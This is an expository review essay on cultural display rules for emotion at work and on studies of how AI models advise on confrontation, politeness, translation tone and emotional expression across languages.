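Lu, Nisbett and Morris describe the problem as a poor fit with American expectations of how leaders talk, not a defect in East Asian employees. An assistant that urges a Korean American engineer to speak up in meetings may well help that engineer under the current rules, but it treats those rules as fixed, when the company could instead learn to notice quieter candidates. The statistical link also doesn't prove that an employee who becomes more assertive will get promoted. The employee might face *backlash*, a penalty for behavior that breaks a stereotype.

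### What models recommend in 13 languages

A person with a difficult colleague can raise the problem, work around it or avoid the colleague. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested which of these approaches AI models recommend, and whether the recommendation changes with the language of the conversation. They took 600 questions from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, a public English-language advice forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. One of the work questions asks how to get a teammate to stop replying to other people's emails.

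Translation software put the questions into Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Arabic, Persian, Turkish, German, Dutch, Swedish, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The eight models were GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The most capable are much newer than the models in most such audits but are no longer the strongest available.

Won and Hu compared two ways of getting a model to answer as, for example, a Korean speaker. In *native-language generation*, the model receives the question in Korean, answers in Korean, and translates its answer into English for analysis. In *persona prompting*, the model receives the question in English with the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker" and answers in English. A Korean who types a question in Korean gets something close to native-language generation. Researchers often use personas instead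 because they are cheaper, and assume the answers will be much the same.

The answers can be far apart. In one example from GPT-5.5, a user complains that a boyfriend responds to every criticism with "I didn't mean to." The model's Korean answer suggests telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack," while the answer from the imaginary Korean speaker suggests "I'm asking you to take responsibility."

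In a separate task, each model had to choose one of three actions for every question. *Confrontation* meant "directly addressing the issue with the other person or an authority figure". *Disengagement* meant reducing contact, delaying or withdrawing. *Redirection* meant addressing the issue less directly, such as by reframing it, changing the communication channel or finding a mediator.

The name "confrontation" is misleadingly harsh, because that option includes a gentle word with a colleague. All three versions of the analyst's deadline email would count as confrontation, even the one with two apologies. The task therefore measures whether a model advises someone to raise a problem, but not how firm it advises them to be.

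The models chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in English, 28.8% with native-language generation and 32.3% with persona prompting. They chose redirection more often with native-language generation (57.6%) than in English (52.0%).

Won and Hu also ran a control, in which software translated each question into the other language and the model then translated it back and answered in English. Confrontation rates by topic and language group were as follows:

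| Confrontation chosen (%) | Control: translated back into English | Native-language generation | Persona prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 35.4 | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| Work | 28.4 | 23.8 | 24.7 |
| Friends | 37.3 | 32.2 | 35.4 |
| Relationships | 44.0 | 36.6 | 42.0 |
| Family | 32.7 | 23.6 | 28.1 |
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
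| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3 | 30.7 | 33.4 |

Translating the questions back and forth as a control slightly raised the confrontation rate, so garbled translation doesn't explain the drop. When the models received the question in the other language but had to answer in English, the rate was 30.1%. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from the language of the question.

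For work questions, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point, and Won and Hu mark neither figure as statistically significant. Their general finding that personas make models more likely to advise confrontation comes mainly from questions about family and partners. Topic mattered more than method here, since even in the control the models advised confrontation for 28% of work questions and 44% of relationship questions.

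The wording of the models' open-ended advice changed more at work. GPT-4o scored each answer for *social attunement*, or attention to the other person's feelings and the relationship. Compared with English answers to the same work questions, native-language answers scored 0.64 standard units lower and persona answers scored 0.98 lower. But the control answers also scored 0.39 lower, so translation may account for more than half of the drop in native-language answers.

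Translation explains less of the loss in practical guidance, such as planning what to say and anticipating the reply. On work questions, native-language answers fell 0.61 units below the English ones and persona answers fell 1.13 below, but the control fell only 0.18 below. People who ask about a work problem in their native language may therefore get less help with what to do next. Nearly all the differences between the two methods had the same direction when Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge instead of GPT-4o, so they probably don't depend on the choice of judge.

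The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 38.4% of the control cases but only 19.3% with native-language generation, and it alone accounts for more than a third of the average drop. The largest Gemma model's rate fell only from 48.9% to 46.3%. With native-language generation, rates ranged from 18.7% to 46.3% across models but only from 23.0% to 34.1% across language groups, so a user's choice of assistant could easily matter more than the language they type in.

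The order of the language groups matches national stereotypes, with East Asian languages the least confrontational and Germanic ones the most. Won and Hu caution that the patterns are "not evidence about real language communities", because they did not compare the answers with those of actual speakers. The dilemmas also came from an English-language forum and may reflect its users' assumptions, and the description "a native Korean speaker" does not specify age or occupation.

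In most languages, personas chose confrontation more often than native-language generation did. Won and Hu checked whether poor translations had caused the differences between the two methods by keeping only the closest translations. This left just 139 of the 600 Japanese questions, but the direction of the difference stayed the same in each of the 12 languages. The result is therefore fairly solid as a description of models, but it can't show whether 23% is the right rate for someone in Seoul or Osaka.

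In *Culture-Conscious AI for Conflict Resolution Coaching*, Kim and Fong advise managers to have a model play each party to a dispute, with that person's culture specified. This popular technique calls for caution because the role-play may sound convincing and still recommend something the same model would not recommend when prompted in that person's language.

### When to refuse the coffee

A test of Persian etiquette includes a comparison with people, which Won and Hu's study lacks. *Taarof* is a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse offers they would like to accept. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a guest who twice turns down the host's offer of food.

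*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios, about 70% of which call for taarof. Several are set at work, where always refusing an offer at first would be a bad rule. In one, a boss gets up for coffee and offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. But in another, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, who should accept because declining could seem disrespectful.

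GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behavior, and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people:

| Replies that matched Persian norms (%) | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models, lowest to highest | 34–42 | 76–93 |

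So the models behaved much like foreigners. They had the most trouble with requests and compliments, which are both common at work. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies to scenarios that called for taarof as polite, but only 41.7% of them fitted Persian norms. An evaluation that measured only politeness would have missed the problem.

The models did much better when the researchers wrote the scenarios in Persian. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that they didn't apply in English, even though the English scenarios were explicitly set in Iran. An Iranian engineer in Toronto who asks in English how to answer an Iranian manager would get the weaker performance. Language had a similar effect on the Thai employees' questionnaire answers.

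Showing Llama 3 a dozen examples raised its score on the taarof scenarios in the test set from 37% to 58%, and further training on preferred and rejected replies raised it to 79%, close to the native speakers' score. The knowledge is therefore not hard to add, at least for scenarios that resemble the training ones.

An AI assistant can give a correct reply for a bad reason. When a female co-worker in Iran offered to share lunch, GPT-4o declined, which is the usual first response in taarof. But it explained that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders", and taarof has no such rule in that situation. A user who asked for advice and got this explanation would learn something false about Iranian offices.

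*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that the benchmark covers only one narrow type of social interaction. That is fair if the aim is to grade a model on Persian culture as a whole, but less fair if the aim is to help someone decide whether to accept the coffee. A bigger weakness is that each group had only 11 people. Even the native speakers departed from the expected answer in almost a fifth of the taarof scenarios, so the norm leaves room for disagreement.

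The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and a version of Llama 3 trained on Persian text. All are far behind the best models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published taarof scores for newer models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still relies on the 2025 result. Current models probably do better, because changing the language or providing a few examples helped the old ones so much.

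Users may also want a warning when a message would be badly received abroad. Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, tested whether GPT-4o could detect violations of cultural norms in 512 short exchanges, many of them about work. It detected 36% of the violations, with almost no false alarms. The rate was 67% for clashes over rank, such as when an employee asks a manager for guidance on a presentation and is told it isn't necessary, but under 5% for clashes over tolerance for uncertainty.

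These percentages are less reliable than they look. Weng and colleagues made the 512 exchanges from only eight originals by changing the speakers' ages, genders and nationalities. Only four of the originals contained a violation, and in one of those a colleague tells someone who is nervous about pitching an idea, "You shouldn't be so worried about it," which many people would call ordinary reassurance.

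### American emails in Japanese

An accurate translation can still follow the wrong norms of politeness. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of an American who asks a Japanese colleague whether a report will be ready by five. The colleague may reply "It is possible" to signal doubt, and the American may take it as a yes.

In one study, American employees of a large technology company wrote five emails to a supervisor. They asked for a two-day extension, declined an event outside working hours, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data, and gave thanks for an approval. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese three times, with a different prompt each time. The shortest prompt asked only for a translation. A fuller prompt said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, natural tone.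 The longest also explained Japanese business etiquette.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a respectful ending such as *-san*. When the prompt identified the reader, it switched to family names. With the etiquette guide, it also used job titles. With both longer prompts, it intensified apologies and thanks, and stopped thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing. But its requests, refusals and objections did not become consistently more indirect. With only five emails, the counts behind these comparisons are tiny.

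Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations as if they were the supervisor. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tone's appropriateness at 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 when the prompt described the reader, and 5.83 with the etiquette guide. Their willingness to go along with the email was 5.41, 5.55 and 5.64, respectively. The later journal version, *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), reports that both longer prompts did better than the plain one but did not differ significantly from each other. Most users could therefore describe the reader and leave out the etiquette guide.

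The gains are real but small. Even the plain translation scored well above the middle of the scale, so it probably wouldn't have offended many supervisors. The raters had no email by a Japanese employee for comparison, so the scores don't measure how close GPT-4.5 came to what one would have written. The newer models that Sakai and colleagues tested also softened their emails more when prompted in Japanese.

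The raters never saw the English originals, so they couldn't notice when a translation changed the facts. In the request for an extension, the American employee explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. When GPT-4.5 was given the etiquette guide, it added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may well read this as ordinary humility. But if the American head office later has the email translated back into English, the employee will seem to have admitted a mistake that the original never mentioned.

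## Human rules for showing emotion at work

Someone who decides not to apologise for a late project may still have to decide how much irritation to show the colleague who delayed it. That decision is guided by display rules, the learned norms for showing emotion. An assistant that changes "I'm furious this was dropped" to "I was disappointed to see this delayed" is also following a display rule, possibly one the user doesn't share. Psychologists have studied display rules for more than 50 years, but they began with facial expressions, and much of their evidence isn't about offices.

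### Faces in private and in company

Charles Darwin argued that people everywhere express certain emotions with the same facial expressions. Anthropologists such as Margaret Mead and Ray Birdwhistell saw huge differences between cultures and concluded that people learn facial expressions much as they learn a language. To account for both observations, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed in 1969 that people share the same basic expressions, but that each culture teaches its members when to hide, exaggerate or replace them. Ekman (1993) explained that these display rules could conceal what cultures have in common.

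The proposal is hard to disprove, because a researcher can attribute any similarity between two countries to biology and any difference to a display rule. To test it properly, researchers have to observe people who have the same feelings, first alone and then with others.

Friesen used a hidden camera to record the faces of 50 Japanese and American undergraduates as they watched neutral and stressful films. Researchers then coded the students' facial muscle movements during three minutes of each kind of film and counted expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Matsumoto describes the procedure in *Culture and Emotional Expression*. When the students were alone, the two groups made much the same faces about equally often, with a correlation of 0.88. When an experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans.

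The experiment therefore measured the students' facial expressions, not what they felt or what rule they thought they were following. Matsumoto writes that the Japanese students "presumably" smiled because they had learned to mask negative feelings in front of someone of higher status. Other accounts omit the "presumably" and disagree about who the observer was. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, describe a high-status experimenter, while Paoli, Giubilei and De Gregorio (2022), in *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life*, describe a stranger. The difference matters when applying the result at work, because a rule about superiors and a rule about strangers imply opposite behaviour towards a boss of ten years.

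The psychologist Alan Fridlund raised a more serious objection in the 1990s. He pointed out that the usual story leaves out that an experimenter was interviewing the students when their faces differed. The Japanese students may have been smiling at the person asking them questions. On that reading, the experiment found a difference in politeness, and nothing in the recordings shows that the smiles covered up disgust. Fridlund also rejected the idea that people show a true face in private and a managed one in public. He thought facial expressions were mainly signals to other people.

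A 2001 experiment by Matsumoto and Kupperbusch partly answers him. They sorted participants by their own values instead of their nationality, comparing people who leaned towards individualism, which puts personal goals first, with people who leaned towards collectivism, which puts the group first. Everyone watched pleasant and unpleasant films. The two groups reported similar feelings, but the collectivists hid more of them when an experimenter was present. They hid positive feelings as well as negative ones, so a habit of smiling politely at the experimenter can't be the whole explanation.

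Outside the laboratory, Matsumoto and Willingham photographed 84 judo competitors from 35 countries at the 2004 Olympics. None of the silver medallists smiled on losing the final, but 54 of the 56 athletes photographed at the medal ceremonies smiled on receiving a medal. Nearly everyone seems to have followed the rule that one should be a good loser. According to Gallant and colleagues, a later analysis of these athletes found that cultural differences appeared within a few seconds of the first reaction, when those from collectivist countries masked their emotions more. A person writing an email has much longer to replace the first reaction with a more acceptable one.

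The claim that people share the same basic expressions is more doubtful than the claim that they manage their expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used statistical models to predict people's feelings from their facial movements. For Japanese participants, predictions correlated with feelings at 0.80 when the model was trained on other Japanese participants, but at only 0.01 when it was trained on Americans. The gap was smaller for American participants, at 0.70 for the American model and 0.54 for the Japanese one. However, Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely alike across cultures and that posed ones vary more.

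### Putting a number on a rule

Filming people in several countries is slow and expensive, so most researchers ask about display rules in questionnaires. The standard one, the Display Rule Assessment Inventory, names an emotion and a social situation and asks what a person should do. It offers six answers, illustrated here with an employee who is irritated because a colleague's figures have arrived late:

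| Answer | Researchers' term | What the employee might write |
|---|---|---|
| Show more than you feel | Amplify | "This is completely unacceptable." |
| Show it as you feel it | Express | "I'm annoyed that these are late." |
| Show less than you feel | Deamplify | "It would have helped to have these earlier." |
| Show it together with another expression | Qualify | "I'm a bit annoyed, but I know you've had a terrible week." |
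| Show nothing | Neutralise | "Received." |
| Show something else | Mask | "No problem at all, thanks!" |

Researchers often use *suppress* to cover both showing less emotion than one feels and showing none. Readers can't tell from a message's polite tone which rule the writer followed. For example, the last message in the table could come from someone who isn't irritated or from someone who is masking irritation.

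For *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008), Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues gave the inventory to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Everywhere, people thought they should regulate their emotions to some extent and show more emotion to their own group than to outsiders. People in individualist countries favored showing more emotion overall than people in collectivist countries did, and the two groups also had different norms for particular emotions.

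Overall expressiveness only partly follows a divide between open Westerners and reserved Asians. Zimbabwe and Canada ranked highest, and Indonesia and Hong Kong ranked lowest. Switzerland and Italy were also in the lower part of the ranking, although both count as fairly individualist. Country averages all fell between roughly 0.4 and 0.5 on the inventory's scale. In an earlier comparison of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Russia, differences between the countries remained even after researchers accounted for each person's individualism.

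Another explanation is migration. *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* compares countries that received migrants from many places over the past 500 years, such as Argentina and New Zealand, with countries that received them from few, such as Finland and South Korea. People without a common language and customs have to make their feelings easy to read. Other researchers reanalysed the 32-country data and found that this history helped explain how openly people thought they should express emotion.

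Parents may pass such rules on to their children. *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts* (Jaramillo, Rendón et al., 2017) reports that German parents usually encourage children to express anger or dissatisfaction because they see it as practice in asserting oneself, while parents in India tend to play down the frustrating event and help the child accept it. Psychologists call anger and pride *disengaging* emotions because they set a person apart from others, and friendliness and guilt *engaging* emotions because they connect people. A workplace that rewards one kind more than the other therefore favors employees who were raised to show that kind.

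A country's average is still a poor guide to any one of its people. In Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott's international survey of emotional experiences, most of the variation in ratings was between individuals in the same country, and only a small part was between countries. The survey covered what people felt and expressed, not what they thought they should express, but there is little reason to expect people to agree more closely about the rules.

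A British questionnaire suggests the same. In *The Expression Regulation Scale (ERS)*, Monaghan, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 1,013 UK residents, matched to the census for age, sex and ethnicity, how they should express 64 emotions. Participants answered on a slider from −100 (hide it completely) through 0 (express it as felt) to 100 (express much more than felt). These scores were meant to be easier to interpret than those of the older inventory, which converts "show more than you feel" to 1.10 and "show it as you feel it" to 0.94.

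The researchers sorted the emotions into three groups and kept eight from each for the final scale. *Affiliative* emotions, such as joy and sympathy, bring people together. *Vulnerable* emotions, such as sadness and fear, ask for support, and *disruptive* ones, such as anger and contempt, can damage relationships. The average scores were:

| Situation | Affiliative | Vulnerable | Disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
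| In private, with people one is close to | 24 | −10 | −20 |
| In private, with people one is not close to | 20 | −32 | −42 |
| In public, with people one is close to | 13 | −43 | −51 |
| In public, with people one is not close to | 10 | −50 | −56 |

Participants thought they should hold back fear and sadness in public almost as much as anger. People who favored hiding fear and sadness also tended to favor hiding anger, so the data nearly supported combining the three emotions into one group. Monaghan and colleagues kept anger separate partly because theories of emotion treat showing fear or sadness as a request for help and showing anger as a challenge. The distinction seems right for offices, where "I'm worried we'll miss this" and "I'm angry that we'll miss this" are likely to get different replies.

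Even within this country, opinions varied widely. For disruptive emotions in public with people one isn't close to, the middle half of the answers ran from −81, close to hiding the feeling completely, to −34, closer to showing a little less than one feels. Two British colleagues could easily disagree about whether a mildly irritated email is honest or rude, even if they share a culture. However, the scale doesn't cover work specifically, and a colleague may be neither close nor distant.

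### Smiles for customers, restraint for colleagues

Studies that do ask about work suggest that people expect more restraint there. Christina Moran, James Diefendorff and Gary Greguras (2013) asked people in the United States and Singapore about display rules at work and outside it, and respondents generally thought they should control their emotions more at work. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues describe an American belief that people should leave feelings and personal relationships out of their work. The 2013 findings are consistent with that belief but suggest that it isn't only American.

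Which emotions people should restrain depends on the job. Cheshin (2020), in *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*, reports that service employers around the world tend to want staff to smile at customers and hide irritation. Funeral directors have to look solemn, and bill collectors may have to sound more impatient than they feel. Cheshin finds that in organisations more generally, at least in Western societies, people are expected to keep even positive emotions fairly controlled, and colleagues regard those who don't as unprofessional.

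The same company can therefore expect its receptionist to smile broadly at every visitor and its analysts to respond to a record quarter with a restrained "Great result, well done all." An analyst who writes "I'm SO happy!!!" may seem less serious, though the message offends no one. Cheshin also cites an experiment in which others judged people who appeared very happy to be gullible and took advantage of them. So advice to "sound more enthusiastic" could suit a message to a customer but weaken one in a negotiation.

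Customers seem to be a special case in many countries. When Alicia Grandey and colleagues (2010) surveyed employees in the United States, France, Israel and Singapore, they found broad agreement that staff should hide anger from customers, and more room for showing it to colleagues. Staff may still think about smiling differently from country to country. In earlier work, Grandey and colleagues found that American and French service employees managed their emotions differently. According to a summary by Yang, Chen and Zhao (2019) in *Emotional Labor*, the researchers attributed this to an "institutional" orientation in the United States and an "impulsive" one in France. In sociology, people with an institutional orientation see their real selves in meeting a standard, while those with an impulsive orientation see them in spontaneous feeling, and so would take an instruction to smile at everyone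 as an instruction to be fake.

Yang and colleagues then studied service workers in China, where the usual theory predicts restraint. One researcher worked in a three-star hotel for a month, and the team later interviewed 35 employees and collected written answers from 110 more about heavy workloads and conflicts with customers. The written answers included 271 statements about controlling emotions, such as "The customer is always right", 129 about expressing negative emotions, such as "I get into fights with customers", and only 25 about expressing positive ones. Many employees openly said that they break the norm of harmony, but the counts don't show how often Chinese staff lose their tempers, because the questions asked about stressful moments.

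Status also matters, and its effect varies by country. In Matsumoto's *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules* (1990), American and Japanese participants rated how appropriate it was to show different emotions in different situations. According to the summary in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Display Rules*, Americans found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while Japanese participants found them more appropriate towards outsiders and people of lower status. An American who vents to a trusted teammate and a Japanese manager who snaps at a junior could each be following a rule that the other finds strange.

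*Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana* (Dzokoto, Osei-Tutu and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison of Japan, Canada and the United States. Japanese participants changed their rules for showing powerful emotions such as anger depending on the other person, and the North Americans did not. Paoli and colleagues add that the two groups didn't differ over sadness or fear. Advice to "hide your feelings from a Japanese client" would therefore be too broad.

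### The same anger from different people

Workplaces allow some anger. Cheshin describes the Dual Threshold Model of Anger, in which employees show anger only when it crosses one threshold, and the anger becomes improper if it crosses a second, higher one. If it stays below the first, other people don't learn about the problem. Anger between the two can get the problem fixed, but anger above the second draws attention to the employee's behavior instead. The gap is wider for supervisors than for their subordinates.

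Gender may also affect how people judge anger. Earlier experiments found that observers gave more status to job candidates, co-workers and politicians who expressed anger. In *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?* (2008), Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann tested whether this held for women. Participants watched a video of a job interview in which a man or a woman described losing an account and said it had made them feel either angry or sad. Participants gave the angry man more status than the sad man, but the angry woman less than the sad woman. They proposed a salary of about $38,000 for the angry man and about $23,500 for the angry woman.

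In Brescoll and Uhlmann's second experiment, participants gave lower status to an angry woman than to an unemotional one, whether she was a chief executive or a trainee. They tended to explain a woman's anger by her personality and a man's by what had happened to him. In a third experiment, the speaker gave an outside reason for the anger, which reduced the status penalty for women.

That last result is the most useful one for somebody drafting a complaint. Writing "I'm angry that the client list was changed without telling me" instead of "I'm really angry about this" gives the reader a cause for the anger, so they don't have to guess one. But a woman who follows this advice has to justify a feeling that a man might be able to state without explanation.

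Neither half of the 2008 finding is secure. Porat and Levy Paluck (2024) question the accepted view that anger raises a person's status at work, a view that rests on a few highly cited experiments. Other experiments suggest that very strong anger can lower a person's status. Cheshin's review cites one study in which observers rated angry leaders as less effective and another in which angry managers in construction seemed more effective. *Who respects an angry woman?* (Tierney, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues, 2025), a crowdsourced project whose researchers included Uhlmann, re-examined the link between gender, emotion and status. The 2008 salary figures should not be used to estimate how much an angry email would lower someone's salary today, because they came from strangers who watched a short video of an invented candidate.

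*Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* describes contradictory evidence on race and gender together. In 2012, Livingston and colleagues found that white women lost status for being dominant towards an employee but Black women did not. Later research on politicians found that Black women suffered the most for dominance, and research on anger found that race made no difference to the penalty for women. Twelve years after the 2012 experiment, nobody had published a direct replication of it.

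Interviews give a less tidy but more realistic picture than these experiments. For *Are Some Emotions Marked "Whites Only"?* (2010), the sociologist Adia Harvey Wingfield interviewed Black professionals in the United States about the emotional rules of their workplaces. Officially, everyone had to be pleasant and control their irritation. In practice, her interviewees said, white colleagues could sometimes lose their tempers without lasting harm, but they could not, because their anger would confirm a stereotype. Being pleasant was also harder for them, since it could mean staying friendly after a racist remark.

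Wingfield's interviews can't show how common these experiences are or how colleagues would have reacted to the anger. But they reveal a problem that a questionnaire about "the rule at work" would miss. If a company allows mild anger and an assistant tells everyone so, the advice may be accurate for a white manager but risky for a Black colleague. An assistant that advises the Black colleague to stay calm avoids that risk by accepting the unequal rule.

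Researchers have studied sadness less than anger. Cheshin cites research in which leaders who showed sadness in a crisis made a better impression than those who showed anger. But Cheshin also cites a study in which medical students who cried faced ridicule and seemed unprofessional. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the students had low rank and showed a stronger emotion.

### Students, self-reports and passports

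Most of the evidence on display rules is what people say about how they should behave, which has its own biases. Dzokoto and colleagues describe a study in which Americans approved of showing six emotions, including anger and happiness, more readily than Japanese participants did. Part of that gap came from a difference in *self-deceptive enhancement*, the tendency to see oneself in an unrealistically good light. Some of the apparent difference in emotional rules may therefore reflect how people answer questionnaires.

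Even *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Albert and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12,549 people in 48 nations, compared what people said they felt with what they said they expressed. Some large studies do measure actual behavior. One that Gallant and colleagues include recorded the faces of 740,984 people in 12 countries and found that those in individualist countries furrowed their brows more. But those people were watching commercials, so the finding is little evidence of how they would look at a manager who had just upset them.

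Many of the other participants were students, including Friesen's 50 undergraduates and most of the respondents in the 32-country survey. Students can describe their country's manners, but many have never had to answer an unreasonable client or refuse a boss. Brescoll and Uhlmann's participants included working adults, but they judged a stranger they would never work with.

Emotion researchers have long treated countries as cultures. Matsumoto (1989) complained that all cross-cultural research on emotion had defined culture by country, which left researchers with little more than anecdotes to explain the differences they found. Thirty-seven years later, Gallant and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about studies that group very different populations under labels such as "East Asian". Differences within a country can be substantial. Matsumoto (1993) showed that display rules vary between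 ethnic groups in the United States, and the research on migration finds differences in smiling and laughter within the United States as well as between countries.

Africa has received especially little attention. A follow-up to the 32-country survey covered 33 countries, but only Nigeria and Zimbabwe were African. Dzokoto and colleagues doubted that asking people directly about display rules would work well in Ghana, where many people prefer to communicate indirectly and pay less attention to emotion in everyday talk. They studied a collection of Akan proverbs instead and found sayings that discourage displaying emotions such as pride and make each person responsible for controlling their feelings. Zimbabwe, however, had one of the highest scores for expressiveness in the 32-country survey, so an "African" display rule would not help an employee in Accra any more than a "Western" one would.

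## The emotional tone that models write and recommend

Nobody appears to have published an audit of what AI assistants advise people who have cried in a meeting or who want their boss to know they are angry. Researchers have tested which emotions models choose when they answer as a person, what tone they give to emails, and how their editing changes the emotional words in a text. This evidence is indirect, and much of it isn't about work, but it gives some idea of the display rules that models follow.

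### Friendliness, pride and anger

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave six models a survey that 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile had already answered. The Americans were all white and non-Hispanic, so the researchers call them European Americans. The survey described four events: doing well in an exam or assignment, doing badly in one, and hearing that something good or bad had happened to friends or family. Participants rated how strongly they would express various emotions when discussing each event with friends and family, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly).

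The engaging emotions were friendly feelings, closeness to others, guilt and shame. Guilt belongs in this group because people feel it when they have let others down, and it prompts them to repair the relationship. The disengaging emotions were pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration. The paper's definitions and discussion of the results classify anger and guilt this way, but one table mistakenly swaps their labels.

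Overall, the European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly than engaging ones, and the Latin Americans did the reverse. Each model then answered as a white American, a Mexican and a Chilean, 190 times per question. All six models favored engaging emotions for both groups, which was the opposite of the European Americans' actual pattern.

Five of the six models still rated anger and frustration above guilt and shame, as people did. Both models and people also rated friendliness and closeness above pride and self-esteem. But European Americans' preference for anger over guilt was stronger than their preference for friendliness over pride, while the reverse was true of the models. If the same pattern holds at work, it would probably affect how an assistant announces a success more than how it words a complaint. For example, it might write "I'm so grateful to the team" instead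 of "I'm proud of what I built."

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of points that respondents used on the six-point scale:

> N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. N is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if the answers are spread evenly. N was 4.94 for the American participants but averaged 2.79 for models answering as Americans. For Mexicans and Chileans it was 5.26, compared with 3.30 and 3.23 for the models. The comparison is a bit unfair, because about 200 different people will vary more than one imaginary person with no age, job or temperament. But making the models' output more random didn't make most models' answers more varied, and it didn't consistently bring the answers closer to people's.

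The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 on average) than with human ratings (0.47). Someone who dislikes one assistant's emotional style may therefore find much the same style in another. Won and Hu, however, found that models differ widely in how often they recommend confrontation.

Two further tests complicate the result. The Mexican and Chilean personas had received their questions in Spanish, and switching to English brought the answers closer to those of real Mexicans and Chileans. Persian prompts had helped with taarof, so asking in the local language does not reliably produce local norms. The researchers also made the models choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion. For the white American persona, GPT-4o mini chose the engaging one 54.8% of the time and DeepSeek R1 54.4%, both close to even. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 45.4% of the time, but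 Qwen 3 still chose it 69% of the time. Some of the original bias may therefore come from rating emotions one at a time.

The other two models were Phi 4 and a small version of Mistral, and all six are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The survey also didn't cover work, where people may hide pride that they would gladly show their family.

Naming a nationality in a prompt can also produce stereotypes. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked four small models what people from 110 countries would feel in various situations. The models attributed shame more often to people from Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often to Africans. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 predicted shame for a Chinese person, frustration for an Indian and anxiety for an American. A user who mentions being Chinese to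 get better advice could instead get advice for a feeling they don't have.

### Calming down or speaking up

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to an audit of advice about anger or tears. *Emotional labor* is the effort of managing one's feelings to show the emotions others expect. Psychologists distinguish *surface acting*, or faking an emotion, from *deep acting*, or changing the feeling itself, for example by looking at the situation differently. People can also show what they actually feel.

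Saim and Jiang took 500 short descriptions of emotional events from an existing collection and had GPT-5.4 add another person to each scene. In one scene, colleagues are bullying the narrator while a newer coworker watches. The narrator can respond in one of three ways: give a short laugh while their hands shake; decide that the insults reflect the bullies' own problems and answer in an even voice; or step back and tell the bullies to stop, with a breaking voice.

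In a sample of 50 scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose to change the feeling in 68%, show it in 22% and fake a different one in 10%. Five models playing fictional characters also usually preferred to change the feeling, though less strongly. Saim and Jiang suggest that models avoid faking because texts tend to describe it unfavorably.

The way the researchers built the options may have contributed to this result. GPT-5.4 wrote them all, and its instructions required the faking option to include a sign of the hidden feeling, such as the shaking hands, so faking never quite worked. In the bullying scenario, the only person who clearly objects is the one whose voice breaks. A model that prefers composure there must also pass up the objection, although a real employee could say "Stop" in an even voice. The test suggests that GPT-5.4 favors composure, but it can't show whether the model would discourage someone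 from speaking up.

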